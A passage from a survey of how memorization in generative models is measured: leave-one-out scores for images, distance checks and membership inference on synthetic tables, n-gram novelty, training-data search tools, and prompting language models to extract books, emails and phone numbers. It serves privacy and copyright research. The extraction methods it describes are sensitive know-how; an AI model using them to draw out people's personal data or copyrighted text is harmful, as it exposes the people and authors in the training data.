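Instead of looking at samples, van den Burg and Williams measure how much the probability of a training image x depends on its being in the training set D:

M(x) = log P(x | D) − log P(x | D without x)

A score of 0 means that leaving the image out of training doesn't change its probability. For one handwritten digit, the log-probability was about −178 when the model trained without it and −97 when the model trained with it. The difference of 81 means that including the digit made it about 10³⁵ times as probable. Without it in training, the digit was an extreme outlier; with it, the digit was about as probable as an average example of the same digit.

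Retraining a model for every image would take too long, because CelebA, one of their datasets, has 162,770 training photographs. Instead, they split the data into ten parts, trained ten models that each left out one part, and repeated this with ten different splits. For each image, 90 of the resulting 100 models were trained on it and 10 were not. The score compares the average probability that the two groups assigned to the image.

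They then compared this score with a nearest-neighbor test. For each training photograph in CelebA, they divided the distance to the closest held-out photograph by the distance to the closest generated one, so a value above 1 would suggest memorization. The two measures were not strongly correlated. This may be partly because the test compared pixels, which is a poor way to find copies, and because a limited batch of samples may contain nothing near a memorized photograph. But the measures would probably differ even with a better distance and more samples, because an ordinary generated face, like the plain blue sky, can be very close to a training example without depending on it.

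The memorized images are also not easy to pick out by their log-probabilities under a model trained on them. Van den Burg and Williams looked at the 5% of CelebA photographs with the highest memorization scores. More than half had log-probabilities within the range that covers the middle 90% of the training set.

The score requires a model that assigns probabilities to images, at least approximately, and many generators don't. Like other leave-one-out comparisons, it misses images with many duplicates. A researcher can summarize a whole model by the average score or the 95th percentile, but van den Burg and Williams warn that these figures may not be comparable between datasets. Influence estimates extend the leave-one-out idea from the probability of a training example to the model's outputs.

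### Synthetic tables of personal records

Hospitals, banks and statistical agencies can use generative models to produce synthetic tables, whose rows resemble the records of real people. Many developers and researchers use a measure called distance to closest record (DCR) to support claims that such a table is private. DCR is the nearest-neighbor distance applied to rows. The distance between two rows typically combines the differences in their numerical columns with the number of other columns that don't match.

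*The DCR Delusion* (Yao, Krčo and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual check. The evaluator measures the distance from each synthetic row to the training table, takes the 5th percentile of these distances, and does the same for held-out rows. The synthetic table passes if its 5th percentile is at least as large. In a synthetic table of 100,000 rows, the 5th percentile is roughly the distance of the 5,000th-closest row, so nearly 5,000 rows could be exact copies of training records and the table would still pass if the rest were far enough away. Some evaluators also count exact matches, which would reveal those copies.

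A stricter privacy test is membership inference, in which an attacker who already has someone's record tries to work out whether it was in the training data. Membership alone can reveal sensitive information, such as a person's diagnosis if the model was trained only on patients with a certain disease.

Yao and colleagues ran such attacks on tables that had passed the distance check. They combined three datasets with three older kinds of generator to produce more than 10,000 synthetic tables. For each target record, they trained 1,000 practice models, half with the record and half without, and used the models' output to learn which patterns indicated that a model had trained on the record. They then tried the attack on tables from another 1,000 models, half of which had trained on the record.

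They measured success by AUC, the chance that the attack gives a higher score to a random table made with the record than to one made without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect attack gives 1. In seven of the nine combinations of dataset and generator, every table passed the distance check, even when the researchers added a count of exact matches and a nearest-neighbor ratio. Most of the nine still had a significant number of records with an AUC of 0.6 or more. The researchers had picked these records for being unusual, so for one combination they attacked all 1,000 training records. The AUC was at least 0.6 for 200 of them and at least 0.8 for 54.

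The most exposed record, with an AUC of 0.94, shows how a table can pass the check and still reveal who was in the data. It belonged to the only person in a US census dataset whose native country was "Holland-Netherlands". Of the models trained on this record, 92% produced at least one row with that country, and models trained without it never did. Those rows were neither copies of the person's record nor the synthetic rows closest to it, because the country is only one of 15 columns and has little effect on the distance.

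The check did no better with diffusion models. All 20 synthetic tables from two diffusion generators passed, but on most of them, an attack that used only generated data identified more than 5% of the training set's members without flagging any non-members. Each test included only 200 non-members, so the true false positive rate could still be as high as about 1.5%.

These attacks assume an attacker who knows which generator produced the table and has plenty of similar data. They measure how much a table can reveal, and a typical attacker would probably learn less. They also don't show that the generators copied anyone's record. Distance to closest record is still a reasonable way to check for widespread copying, but it doesn't prove that a table is private.

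Scassola, Coser and Saccani (2026), in *ReMIA*, found the same contrast. The distance measure rose with the share of real training records they mixed into a table, but it performed poorly when they disguised the records with random noise. They then tested 33 combinations of dataset and generator, and counted a risk as detected if a measure scored better than chance in every repetition.

| Measure | Risk detected | Times the generator must be trained |
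|---|---|---|
| Distance to closest record | 3 of 33 | 1 |
| ReMIA | 24 of 33 | 2 |
| Strongest membership attack, on an unusual record | 19 of 21 | 1,200 |

Scassola and colleagues propose ReMIA as an alternative that needs less computation. It trains the generator on two partly different sets of records to produce two synthetic tables, then trains a classifier to tell the tables apart. If the classifier can also sort the real records into the correct training sets, the tables must contain some information about those records. Scassola and colleagues work for Aindo, a company with its own generator, but their result for the distance check agrees with that of Yao and colleagues, who are mostly at universities.

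Evaluators still use the distance check largely because training many extra models for a membership attack is slow. *Quantifying Membership Disclosure Risk for Tabular Synthetic Data Using Kernel Density Estimators* (2026) gives the example of a company that releases a new synthetic table every week, based on billions of records. Training the extra models before each release would delay it and reduce the table's value. For smaller datasets, evaluators can use both distance checks and membership attacks. *CoRTeC* (2026) reports distance to closest record alongside four membership attacks. It also includes a control that presents real training rows as synthetic ones, to confirm that the attacks can detect copying.

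### One copy in a million

Suppose a model produces a million images and one is an exact copy of a training photograph. The copy changes the average embedding by about a millionth of its difference from the other images, so FID stays the same to several decimal places. FLD loses the contribution of one Gaussian in a million. In the data-copying test with 10,000 held-out images, an ordinary generated image is farther from the training set than about 5,000 of them, while the copy is farther than none, so Z falls by about 0.0002. With 10,000 copies, Z would fall by only about 1.7, and chance alone commonly moves it by 1 in either direction.

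Van den Burg and Williams's score instead gives each training image its own value. One heavily memorized photograph would stand out in a list of the highest scores but would barely change the average.

Dividing the data into clusters makes rare copying easier to detect only if the copies are concentrated in one of them. *Data-Copying in Generative Models* (2023) points out that a model could copy in regions too complicated for the usual clustering method to find. Stein and colleagues recommend searching directly for copied images and reporting their number, although this takes manual work and the cutoff needs tuning. *Coreset-Induced Conditional Velocity Flow Matching* (2026) combines a nearest-neighbor comparison with a direct search. The comparison found no sign of memorization in a model of handwritten digits, but the paper acknowledges that it could have missed rare copies. The separate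 search, which looked for nearly identical pixels, found no copies.

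## How much of a generated text already appears in the training corpus?

Text is easier than images to compare exactly, because it consists of separate words. A program can take any phrase from a model's output and check whether the same words occur in the same order in the training corpus. The usual measure is n-gram novelty. An n-gram is a run of n consecutive words or tokens, and

n-gram novelty = n-grams in the output that occur nowhere in the corpus / all n-grams in the output

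Suppose the whole corpus is two sentences, "The cat sat on the mat" and "A dog slept on the old sofa", and a model produces "The dog slept on the mat".

| Length of run | Runs in the output | New runs | Novelty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | None | 0% |
| 2 | 5 | "the dog" | 20% |
| 3 | 4 | "the dog slept" | 25% |
| 4 | 3 | "the dog slept on", "slept on the mat" | 67% |
| 5 | 2 | Both | 100% |

A sentence can consist entirely of words from the training corpus even if none of its five-word runs appear there, so a novelty figure is meaningful only when reported with n, the number of words in each run. Novelty rises with n in almost any text, because a run that contains a new pair of words is itself new. There are also far more possible long runs than a corpus can hold. A vocabulary of 50,000 words allows 2.5 billion pairs and about 10⁴⁷ ten-word runs, but a trillion-word corpus contains at most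 a trillion ten-word runs.

A person who writes a new essay therefore also produces mostly new ten-word runs. As with images, a model's share of new runs needs a baseline, in this case the share in human text of the same kind that was not in the corpus.

### Searching trillions of tokens

Reading through a trillion tokens for every phrase would take far too long. Liu, Min and colleagues (2024), in *Infini-gram*, use a suffix array instead, which is a list of every position in the corpus, sorted alphabetically by the text that starts there. For "the cat sat on the mat", the sorted list is:

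| Position | Text that starts there |
|---|---|
| 2 | cat sat on the mat |
| 6 | mat |
| 4 | on the mat |
| 3 | sat on the mat |
| 1 | the cat sat on the mat |
| 5 | the mat |

The suffix array stores only the positions: 2, 6, 4, 3, 1, 5. All occurrences of a phrase are next to each other in the list, as the two for "the" are here, so a search works like looking up a word in a dictionary. The program checks the middle of the list, decides which half the phrase must be in, and repeats the check on that half. Searching a trillion positions takes about 40 steps. The count is the number of entries from the first occurrence to the last.

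The infini-gram index takes seven bytes per token. One machine with 128 processors indexed RedPajama, an open collection of 1.4 trillion tokens, in about two days. Counting a phrase of any length then took less than 20 milliseconds on average. Liu and colleagues indexed four collections totaling 5 trillion tokens. *Infini-gram mini* (2025) replaces the suffix array with a compressed index so researchers can search larger collections.

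The same index can also predict text. The program finds the longest ending of the text so far that occurs anywhere in the corpus, c, and counts what follows it:

P(next token is w) = count(c followed by w) / count(c)

If the longest matching ending occurs 40 times in the corpus and "College" follows it 30 times, "College" gets probability 0.75. Liu and colleagues tested this method on human-written documents, after removing from the corpus any documents that overlapped heavily with them. The true next token got a probability above 0.5 in 47% of cases, compared with 29% when the program could look back only four tokens. When the matching ending was at least 15 tokens long, the figure was above 75%. A simple lookup can therefore predict a lot of human writing, so some agreement with the corpus is normal for any author.

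### Models compared with human writers

McCoy, Smolensky and colleagues made the first broad comparison in *How much do language models copy from their training data?* (2021). They trained three kinds of model on 103 million words of Wikipedia and also studied GPT-2, which OpenAI trained on 7.7 billion words from web pages. Each model continued a document it had not seen, with the human author's continuation as the baseline.

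Merrill, Elazar and Smith (2024) repeated the comparison with larger models called Pythia in *Evaluating n-Gram Novelty of Language Models Using Rusty-DAWG*. The Pythia models were trained on the Pile, which has 334 billion tokens.

| Comparison | Length of run | New in human text | New in model text |
|---|---|---|---|
| McCoy and colleagues, Wikipedia models | 2 words | 6% | 2–3% |
| McCoy and colleagues, Wikipedia models | 3 words | 31% | 17–22% |
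| Merrill and colleagues, largest Pythia | 2 tokens | 5% | 8% |
| Merrill and colleagues, largest Pythia | 10 tokens | 98% | 93% |
| Merrill and colleagues, largest Pythia | 100 tokens | 100% | 99% |

The two studies reached opposite results. McCoy and colleagues found that models repeated short runs more than people did, but that their runs of more than six words were new more often than people's. Merrill and colleagues later found that Pythia produced more new pairs than people and fewer new long runs. At ten tokens, 7% of Pythia's runs already appeared in the training corpus, compared with 2% of the human ones. They suggest that their larger models and corpus may explain the difference between the studies. Among the Pythia models, the average length of the match ending at each token rose from 4.2 tokens for the smallest to 6.2 for the largest, compared with 4.7 for the human text.

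The models in the earlier study also copied some long passages despite high average novelty. GPT-2 sometimes reproduced training passages of more than 1,000 words. The Wikipedia corpus contained 159 articles about different years of the Boat Race, a rowing competition, and these articles shared many sentences. All three models trained on Wikipedia generated the same 100-word passage from them, and that passage occurs 56 times in the corpus.

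Merrill and colleagues had trouble finding new human text to use as a baseline. They first tried the Pile's own held-out set, but a quarter of its documents shared a run of 50 tokens with the training corpus, and 2.4% of the 1,000-token samples appeared there in full. Against that baseline, Pythia looked more original than people at every length. The researchers then switched to Reddit posts and scientific papers written after the Pile was complete, and the human figures in the table come from those texts.

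This second baseline contains somewhat different kinds of text from the model's output. Pythia generated text without a prompt, and many of its long matches were software licenses and standard lines of code. One 64-token piece of a license occurs about 45,000 times in the Pile. Reddit posts and scientific papers seldom contain such things, so some of the gap probably comes from the kind of text rather than from whether a model or a person wrote it.

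Sampling settings also affect the novelty of text, as they did for images. When Pythia always generated the most likely token, the share of its ten-token runs that were novel fell from 93% to 69%. McCoy and colleagues found that every setting that raised novelty also lowered the quality of the text, as estimated by how well another language model could predict it.

### The Creativity Index

Novelty at a single length doesn't show how much of a text someone could assemble from existing pieces. Lu, Sclar and colleagues measure this directly in *AI as Humanity's Salieri* (2024). For a minimum length L, they calculate the share of words that are not part of any matching run of L or more words. In the sentence about the dog, with L = 3, "dog slept on the" and "on the mat" cover everything except the first word, so the share is one sixth, or 17%. With L = 4 it is 33%, and with L = 5 it is 100%.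 Their Creativity Index adds up these shares over a range of lengths. For L from 3 to 5, the sentence scores 0.17 + 0.33 + 1 = 1.5.

Lu and colleagues compared novels, poems and speeches with texts that models wrote from the opening sentences of such works, using 900 million web documents as the corpus. The index was higher for the human texts, by 52% for novels, 31% for poems and 115% for speeches. Telling ChatGPT to be bold and creative made no significant difference. The machine text also matched fewer sources. When close paraphrases counted as matches, covering half the words of a passage from a novel took an average of 41 web documents for human text and 13 for machine text.

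The human texts in this comparison came from published authors and famous speakers, so the results don't show how models compare with ordinary writers. Famous works are also widely copied online, and would score zero if the corpus contained them. Lu and colleagues therefore removed documents that copied or quoted the human texts. This was necessary, but removing too much would raise only the human scores. Despite its name, the index measures overlap in wording, so it doesn't show whether expert writers find high-scoring text more creative. Saakyan, Kim and colleagues put that question to 26 expert writers in *Death of the Novel(ty)*.

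### Tracing an answer to its documents

A reader may care less about the percentage than about where a particular phrase came from. Liu, Blanton and colleagues (2025), in *OLMoTrace*, built a public tool for this on top of infini-gram. It works with OLMo, a family of models whose developer, the Allen Institute for AI, publishes all the training data. For the largest model, that is 3.2 billion documents with 4.6 trillion tokens. The tool:

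1. finds every stretch of the answer that appears word for word in the training data and that can't be extended without losing the match;
2. keeps the stretches that are least likely by chance, judging by how common their tokens are;
3. retrieves up to ten documents for each;
4. ranks the documents by how many distinctive words they share with the whole conversation.

For an average answer of 458 tokens, the tool keeps 23 stretches of text in the second step, and the search takes about 4.5 seconds. In one example, OLMo wrote a Tolkien-style story, and the tool traced "I'm going on an adventure" to a piece of hobbit fan fiction. In another, the model solved a competition math problem, and a line of its calculation appeared word for word in the data from the last stage of training.

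Neither match proves that the document caused the output. The model may have calculated the line of arithmetic itself, as with 2 to the 100th power. Liu and colleagues warn users not to treat the retrieved documents as causes of an answer or as evidence that it is true.

### Where word matching fails

Small edits can hide a copy from an exact search. If someone replaces every tenth word of an article with a synonym, 90% of the words are unchanged, but every run of ten words contains a replacement and will probably count as new. A full paraphrase hides more of the copying. "The meeting has been moved to Thursday" and "They rescheduled the meeting for Thursday" share no run longer than two words, and a translation may share only names with the original.

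Code has the same problem, because renaming every variable doesn't change what a program does. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested OLMoTrace on code with renamed variables. OLMoTrace was better than a competing method at finding the source of 7-token excerpts, which seldom include a renamed variable, but with excerpts of more than 15 tokens, its score for ranking the true source near the top was 30 to 45 percentage points lower than the competitor's. The renamed variables broke each excerpt into short pieces that many other programs also contained.

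The opposite error is to treat stock phrases, such as the polite sentence in the earlier email example, as copies. Software licenses and plain statements of well-known facts also match thousands of documents.

*SoftMatcha 2* (Yoneda, Matsushita and colleagues, 2026) allows for small edits in the search. It gives each word an embedding and accepts similar words in its place. To search for "olympics gold medal", it lists the words similar to "olympics" that occur in the corpus and extends each with words similar to "gold". It discards the combinations that never occur, which keeps their number manageable, and then does the same for "medal". It also allows extra or missing words, with a small penalty for words like "the". On 1.4 trillion tokens, 95% of searches took less than 0.28 seconds. The program also found test questions in training corpora that exact searches had missed.

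However, a looser search can match phrases with different meanings. "Gold medal" and "bronze medals" have a similarity of about 0.62 by this measure, although a sentence that is true of one may be false of the other. The program also keeps words in their original order, so it will still miss a sentence that someone has completely restructured.

### Comparing meanings instead of words

Davydov, Prabhu and colleagues (2025), in *Un-Attributability*, go further and search a whole training corpus for passages with a similar meaning. Their method, from the Tübingen AI Center in Germany, has four steps:

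1. Cut the corpus into overlapping chunks of 512 tokens and calculate an embedding for each.
2. Calculate an embedding for the model's output and retrieve the 100 chunks closest to it.
3. Cut the output and the retrieved chunks into pieces of equal length, compare them with ColBERTv2, a slower network that looks at individual tokens in context, and keep the best match for each piece of the output.
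4. Do the same for human text known to be absent from the corpus, and divide the model's score by the human average.

If an output scores 0.60 and the human average is 0.75, dividing the first by the second gives a ratio of 0.8. A ratio below 1 means the output is less similar to the corpus than new human text is. The division is necessary because human text that was certainly not in the corpus still gets substantial scores, which vary with its length and subject.

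Retrieving only 100 candidates appears to be enough, because the best match usually came from the first 20 and rarely from the last ten. The first step takes the most computation. It took about 8,000 hours on high-end GPUs for the corpora of two families of small models, SmolLM and SmolLM2, whose tested versions have 360 million or 1.7 billion parameters.

The revised version of *LLM Generation Novelty Through the Lens of Semantic Similarity* reports results by length, task and type of training. When the models continued a human document, their ratios clustered around 1. Without a document to continue, they wrote text that was closer to the corpus, though the ratio fell as length increased from 50 to 250 to 450 tokens. Davydov and colleagues conclude that models draw on their training data over much longer stretches than word matching had suggested.

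That conclusion depends heavily on the human baseline, which again came from Reddit and scientific papers. The SmolLM corpora contain a lot of educational material. A model writing freely tends to produce similar text, which has many close neighbors in the corpus whether or not the model is reusing a particular passage. The continuations are a fairer test because the model and the human author are writing the same document, and the difference almost disappears in that test.

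To compare tasks, Davydov and colleagues kept only correct answers to mathematics and factual questions, so that nonsense would not count as novelty. Solutions to school mathematics problems had ratios near 1, which makes sense because there are few ways to write a correct one. Answers to TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, mostly had lower ratios.

Instruction tuning, which trains a model further on examples of requests and good responses, lowered the ratio for SmolLM2 on all three tasks (the third was rewriting text). The older SmolLM models showed the effect clearly only on TruthfulQA. Lu and colleagues found the reverse in other models, where training on human preferences reduced the Creativity Index by 30% for exact matches and by 9% when close paraphrases also counted. The two studies used different models, tasks and kinds of extra training, so both results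 may be right.

But the SmolLM result could also be due to a gap in the search, which covered data from the main stage of training and left out the examples used for instruction tuning. When asked how many people were in its family, the tuned SmolLM2 model produced an apology and an explanation that it was an AI. That answer had a ratio of 0.52, which makes it look quite novel, yet Davydov and colleagues acknowledge that instruction tuning explicitly teaches such behavior. Some of the text that looks novel may therefore have been learned from the tuning data that wasn't searched. OLMoTrace avoids this problem by searching the data from every stage of training.

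The ratio is also unreliable for single answers. For one problem about two cars, the SmolLM2 models with and without instruction tuning gave nearly identical solutions, but their ratios were 0.73 and 1.31. When Davydov and colleagues used a different set of human reference answers on TruthfulQA, two models swapped ranks, although the tuned models still had lower ratios than the untuned ones. They present the ratio as a way to compare groups of outputs and say it cannot identify memorized passages.

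### When the training corpus is secret

The developers of many commercial models don't publish their training corpora, so outside researchers have to search a substitute, usually a large collection of public web text. *Measuring Non-Adversarial Reproduction of Training Data in Large Language Models* (2024) did this for answers to ordinary requests. In the most extreme cases, nearly 100% of an answer matched text on the web, often in snippets from several sources.

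A match in a substitute corpus only suggests a source. The model may have learned the words from a different page, or the phrase may be so common that it can't be traced to one page. The page could be newer than the model and may contain text that the model wrote. The evidence is stronger if the match is long, includes unusual details such as a misprint, and comes from a page that existed before training.

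A passage with no match in the substitute corpus may still appear in the true corpus. The model could have copied it from a licensed book, a private archive or a web page that the substitute lacks. Suppose the substitute contains 70% of the documents in the true corpus, and a model copies 100 passages that each appear in only one document. The search will miss about 30 of them, and these will look new. A researcher who knew the 70% figure could correct for this, but outsiders don't know it.

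Lu and colleagues couldn't search all of GPT-4's training data, which included private data and web pages two years newer than their corpus. As a substitute for the missing text, they had three other models, trained on web data of about the same age, continue 150,000 sentences. Passages from human novels had an index 30% higher than GPT-4's, which shows that GPT-4's wording was closer to the other models' than the novelists' was. It doesn't show that the shared phrases were in GPT-4's corpus, because models can also pick up similar habits from similar training on human preferences.

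A company could run a tool like OLMoTrace on its own corpus and report the results without releasing the data. Outsiders who lack access to the corpus can try to elicit training text from the model.

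## How much training data can be drawn out of a model by prompting it?

The standard extraction test for a language model starts with a text from the training corpus. The researcher:

1. takes 100 consecutive tokens, roughly 75 English words;
2. gives the model the first 50 as a prompt;
3. lets the model continue, using greedy decoding;
4. counts the passage as extracted if the model's next 50 tokens match the original exactly.

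*How much more extraction risk do we find when we count near-verbatim cases?* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2026) describes 50 tokens as the shortest output that researchers tend to accept as evidence. The test works best on models that continue a text. Chatbots reply to a prompt instead, so researchers usually test the base model, before it is trained for conversation.

### How many tries would it take?

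Greedy decoding gives one continuation per prompt, so the test can only return yes or no, and that answer can be misleading. In *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search*, Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2026) prompted Llama 1 13B, a Meta model with 13 billion parameters, with the start of a passage from *The Great Gatsby* about Tom and Daisy. The greedy continuation matched the book except that it ended with an ellipsis instead of a period, so the passage failed the test. But the exact text was almost as likely, with a probability of 0.1431 compared with 0.1477 for the version with the ellipsis.

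The probabilistic test measures the generation probability of the last 50 tokens directly, by multiplying the probabilities of the successive tokens. This takes one pass through the model and no sampling. The product, p, is the share of attempts that would return the exact text. If someone tries n times, the chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

For the *Gatsby* passage, a single attempt fails with probability 0.8569. Ten attempts all fail with probability 0.8569¹⁰, or about 0.21, so the chance of getting the exact text at least once is about 79%. With 20 attempts it is about 95%.

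The researcher still has to decide how large p must be before the passage counts as extracted. Cooper and colleagues use 0.1%, or one success per 1,000 attempts on average. This is a high bar for a 50-token passage, which reaches it only if the model gives the right token a probability of about 87% at a typical step. They checked the cutoff on books published after the models were trained, and only stock text and famous quotations came close to it.

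### Allowing for small changes

The probabilistic test still requires an exact match, so a single misprint can hide a memorized passage. The copy of *The Great Gatsby* in one training collection has "whe Daisy" where the novel has "when Daisy". Llama 2 70B had no measurable chance of reproducing the passage with the misprint, but the probability was 0.628 with the word spelled correctly. The researchers sampled only from the model's 40 most likely tokens at each step, and the misspelling was presumably not one of them.

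The near-verbatim test therefore accepts any continuation that differs from the original by at most five tokens, counting each insertion, deletion or replacement as one. Adding up the probabilities of all the acceptable versions is difficult. There are more than a trillion ways to replace just one or two tokens in a 50-token passage, and estimating the total by sampling can take about 100,000 attempts per passage. Cooper and colleagues instead keep the 20 most likely partial continuations at each step, then add the probabilities of the finished continuations that are close enough to the original. Some of the dropped versions might also have qualified, so the true probability is at least as high as this total. For the passage about Tom and Daisy, the total was 0.716, five times the probability of the exact text.

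They applied all three tests to overlapping passages from two novels that were in Llama 2's training data. These are the results for the 70-billion-parameter version:

| Test | *The Great Gatsby* | *Orlando* |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy continuation matches exactly | 7.24% | 0.11% |
| Exact text has a probability of at least 0.1% | 20.91% | 0.31% |
| Near-verbatim versions total at least 0.1% | 32.3% | Just above 0.4% |

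For *The Great Gatsby*, the standard test finds less than a quarter of the passages that the near-verbatim test finds. It misses some passages because their exact text is a likely continuation but not the most likely one, and others because of small differences such as a comma or the spacing around a dash. Of the passages that only the near-verbatim test finds, 80% have no measurable chance of being generated exactly as they appear in the file. Cooper and colleagues suggest that the model may have learned from several editions of the book.

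The same pattern appears in less famous text. On the openings of 10,000 Wikipedia articles, OLMo 2 32B had rates of 0.61%, 1.61% and 2.57% on the three tests.

But the rate depends more on the book than on the test. On every test, the rate for *The Great Gatsby* is more than 60 times the rate for *Orlando*. Even the low rate for *Orlando* may overstate how much of Virginia Woolf's own writing the model memorized, because the two extracted passages that Cooper and colleagues print are quotations, one from an essay by Joseph Addison and one from *Gulliver's Travels*.

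### Two hundred books

Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, measured how much of a particular book a model has memorized. They took 100-token passages starting every ten characters from the beginning of the book to the end. *The Great Gatsby* has 270,870 characters, which gives about 27,000 passages. For each passage, they calculated the probability that the model would generate the second half when given the first.

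They then calculated the book's coverage, the share of its characters that fall inside at least one extracted continuation. Each character appears in roughly 20 continuations and counts as covered if any one of them is extracted. Coverage is therefore normally higher than the share of passages extracted, and the two figures are not comparable.

They ran this procedure on 14 models and 200 books from Books3, a collection of nearly 200,000 books that several developers had used for training. They picked half at random. The other half included popular books, obscure ones and works by authors suing Meta, so the 200 are not a representative sample.

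Most models reproduced little of most books beyond the copyright notice, but there were large exceptions. The table shows three models whose training data included Books3. *Harry Potter* here means the first book in the series, and *Sandman Slim* is a novel by Richard Kadrey, one of the authors suing Meta.

| Model | *Harry Potter*, p of at least 1% | *Harry Potter*, p of at least 50% | *Sandman Slim*, p of at least 1% |
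|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 90.89% | 43.26% | 0.38% |
| Llama 1 65B | 25.48% | 4.40% | 0.27% |
| Pythia 12B | 0.40% | 0.08% | 0.34% |

An average over many books hides this variation. When Cooper and colleagues tested random passages from Books3, they could extract only about 0.6% of them from Llama 3.1 70B, but the memorized text was concentrated in certain books. The model had memorized effectively all of George Orwell's *1984*, while coverage was below 2% for most of the 200 books. An average rate is useful for comparing models, but it gives almost no indication of whether a model has memorized a given author's work.

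High coverage doesn't show that anyone could use the model to reproduce a book, because every prompt in the test came from the book itself. Cooper and colleagues tried to recover *Harry Potter* from Llama 3.1 70B with a six-token prompt from its first line. The model generated 50 tokens at a time, and each new prompt consisted of the most recent text, so the prompts soon contained only the model's own output. At each step, a search compared several possible continuations and kept the most probable. The researchers' only other input was the next chapter heading, which they added at the ends of chapters, where the model tended to stop.

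The result was a nearly exact copy of the 304-page book. Its similarity to the original was 0.992, where 1 is a perfect match, and most of the differences were in formatting. Cooper and colleagues call this an extreme case that does not represent most of the books they tested.

### Model size and repetition

Nicholas Carlini and colleagues recovered hundreds of training sequences from a language model in 2021. By 2022, researchers had found that models reproduce more of their training data when they are larger, when the data contain more copies of a text, and when the prompt includes more of the preceding text. *Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models* (2026) reviews this early work. Newer experiments support all three findings, with some exceptions for individual texts.

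Larger versions of Llama 2 reproduced far more of *The Great Gatsby*. The near-verbatim test extracted 240 of 13,390 passages from the 7-billion-parameter version, 535 from the 13-billion version and 4,324 from the 70-billion version. Among passages extracted from all three, the median probability of reproducing a passage rose from 0.037 in the smallest version to 0.693 in the largest. *Memorization Dynamics of Fill-in-the-Middle Pretraining* (2026) also found that larger models memorized more, in a more controlled experiment that compared models with 1 billion and 3 billion parameters trained under the same conditions.

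However, a model's size is a poor guide to how much of a particular book it has memorized. With 50-token prompts, coverage of Paulo Coelho's *The Alchemist* was about 49.1% for Llama 3.1 70B, but 3.9% for DeepSeek V1 67B and 5.8% for Qwen 2.5 72B. DeepSeek's and Qwen's developers have not said whether these models were trained on Books3, so the gap may come from the training data as well as the training method. Among Meta's models of similar size, all trained on Books3, newer versions typically memorized more of a given book than older ones.

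Repetition may explain why some collections are easier to extract than others. Cooper and colleagues found a rate of 7.80% on the near-verbatim test for Pythia 12B on emails from the energy company Enron, but only 1.88% for OLMo 2 13B, a model of similar size, on the Wikipedia articles. The email collection contains many duplicates, which Pythia's developers did not remove before training. But emails differ from encyclopedia articles in other ways, and the two models were trained differently, so repetition may account for only part of the gap.

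Experiments that insert a chosen number of copies into the training data avoid most of that problem. In one example from *Memorization Dynamics of Fill-in-the-Middle Pretraining*, a book excerpt appeared 128 times in training. An ordinary left-to-right model given 100 tokens of the excerpt had a 71% probability of producing the next 32 exactly. But even with heavy repetition, the models reproduced the beginnings of excerpts much better than passages taken from random positions.

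### When a test finds nothing

Longer prompts can extract memorized text that shorter prompts miss. For Llama 3.1 70B, coverage of Toni Morrison's *Beloved* rose from about 12.5% with the standard 50-token prompts to nearly 80% with 800-token prompts. Coverage of a novel published after the model's training stayed at zero at every prompt length, apart from the copyright notice, so longer prompts do not make just any text extractable.

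Unrelated text before the prompt can also change the result. Satvaty, Sharafi and colleagues (2026), in *Is Memorization Context-Sensitive?*, tested three models on 50,000 passages of web text. They ran each prompt alone, then after the most similar document in a separate collection, and then after the least similar one. Most passages that were extractable under any of these conditions were extractable under all three. Adding a document made some passages unextractable and a smaller number newly extractable. In some cases, only the least similar document made a passage newly extractable.

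Nearly all of these changes involved passages close to the cutoff, which Satvaty and colleagues set very low. A passage counted as extractable if the model would produce its 32-token continuation at least about once in nine million attempts. The newly extractable passages would therefore seldom appear in practice, but the changes still show that whether a passage counts as extractable can depend on the prompt.

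A model does not memorize everything it was trained on. Llama 3.1 70B memorized most of *We Were Eight Years in Power*, by Ta-Nehisi Coates, but some sections could not be extracted even with 800-token prompts, although they were also in the training data. If a publisher tests a model on a book and extracts nothing, the developer may still have trained on that book. The model may have memorized none of it, or the prompts may have been too short or otherwise unsuitable.

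### What appears without an extraction attempt

A prompt copied from a training document is designed to make the model produce the rest of it. People who use a model for other purposes rarely supply such a prompt, so the rates above do not measure how often they would receive training text.

Barmina, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2026), in *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?*, prompted three models with either the first 50 tokens of training documents or ordinary sentences that do not occur in the training data. The models were Comma, which has 7 billion parameters and was trained on openly licensed text; a Danish-English model derived from it; and the much larger OLMo 3 32B. The researchers generated 10,000 outputs for each kind of prompt and counted those that matched a training document in full for at least 50 tokens. There were at most three such outputs in 10,000 with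 ordinary sentences, and between 14 and 52 with the openings of training documents.

The models reproduced more training data when they were given almost no prompt. Without a prompt, OLMo 3's outputs reproduced an average of 2.5% of each training document they matched, compared with 0.9% when it continued the openings of training documents. Most of the text that appeared without a prompt was licenses, code and templates that occur many times in the corpus. For someone worried about a private letter or a novel, the low figures for ordinary sentences are more relevant. But those sentences were not real user requests, and the models had not been trained as assistants.

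Researchers have also recovered training text, including substantial parts of books, from deployed commercial chatbots, according to *Characterizing Memorization in Diffusion Language Models* (Luo, Yu and colleagues, 2026).

### Language models that fill in blanks

The language models discussed so far write from left to right, one token at a time. A diffusion language model starts with a row of blanks and fills them in over several steps, in any order. The blanks replace the random noise that an image diffusion model starts with.

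Luo and colleagues found that these models are more likely to reproduce training text verbatim when they fill in fewer blanks per step. The model chooses the tokens for all the blanks in a step independently. Suppose two blanks should contain either "Los Angeles" or "New York", with equal probability. If the model fills both at once, it may combine "Los" with "York", and it produces "Los Angeles" only a quarter of the time. If it fills the first blank and then chooses the second based on the first, it produces "Los Angeles" half the time.

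To compare the two kinds of model, Luo and colleagues trained one of each with 1.1 billion parameters on the same data, then trained both further on the Enron emails. They also trained LLaDA-8B, a larger diffusion model, on those emails. Each prompt was the 100 tokens before an email address or phone number, and there were 3,000 prompts of each type. They counted an address or number as memorized if 10,000 attempts would have at least a 50% chance of producing it.

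| Model | Email addresses | Phone numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Left to right, 1.1 billion | 213 | 5 |
| Diffusion, 1.1 billion, all blanks at once | 0 | 0 |
| Diffusion, 1.1 billion, one blank per step | 16 | 0 |
| LLaDA-8B, all blanks at once | 9 | 7 |
| LLaDA-8B, one blank per step | 179 | 23 |

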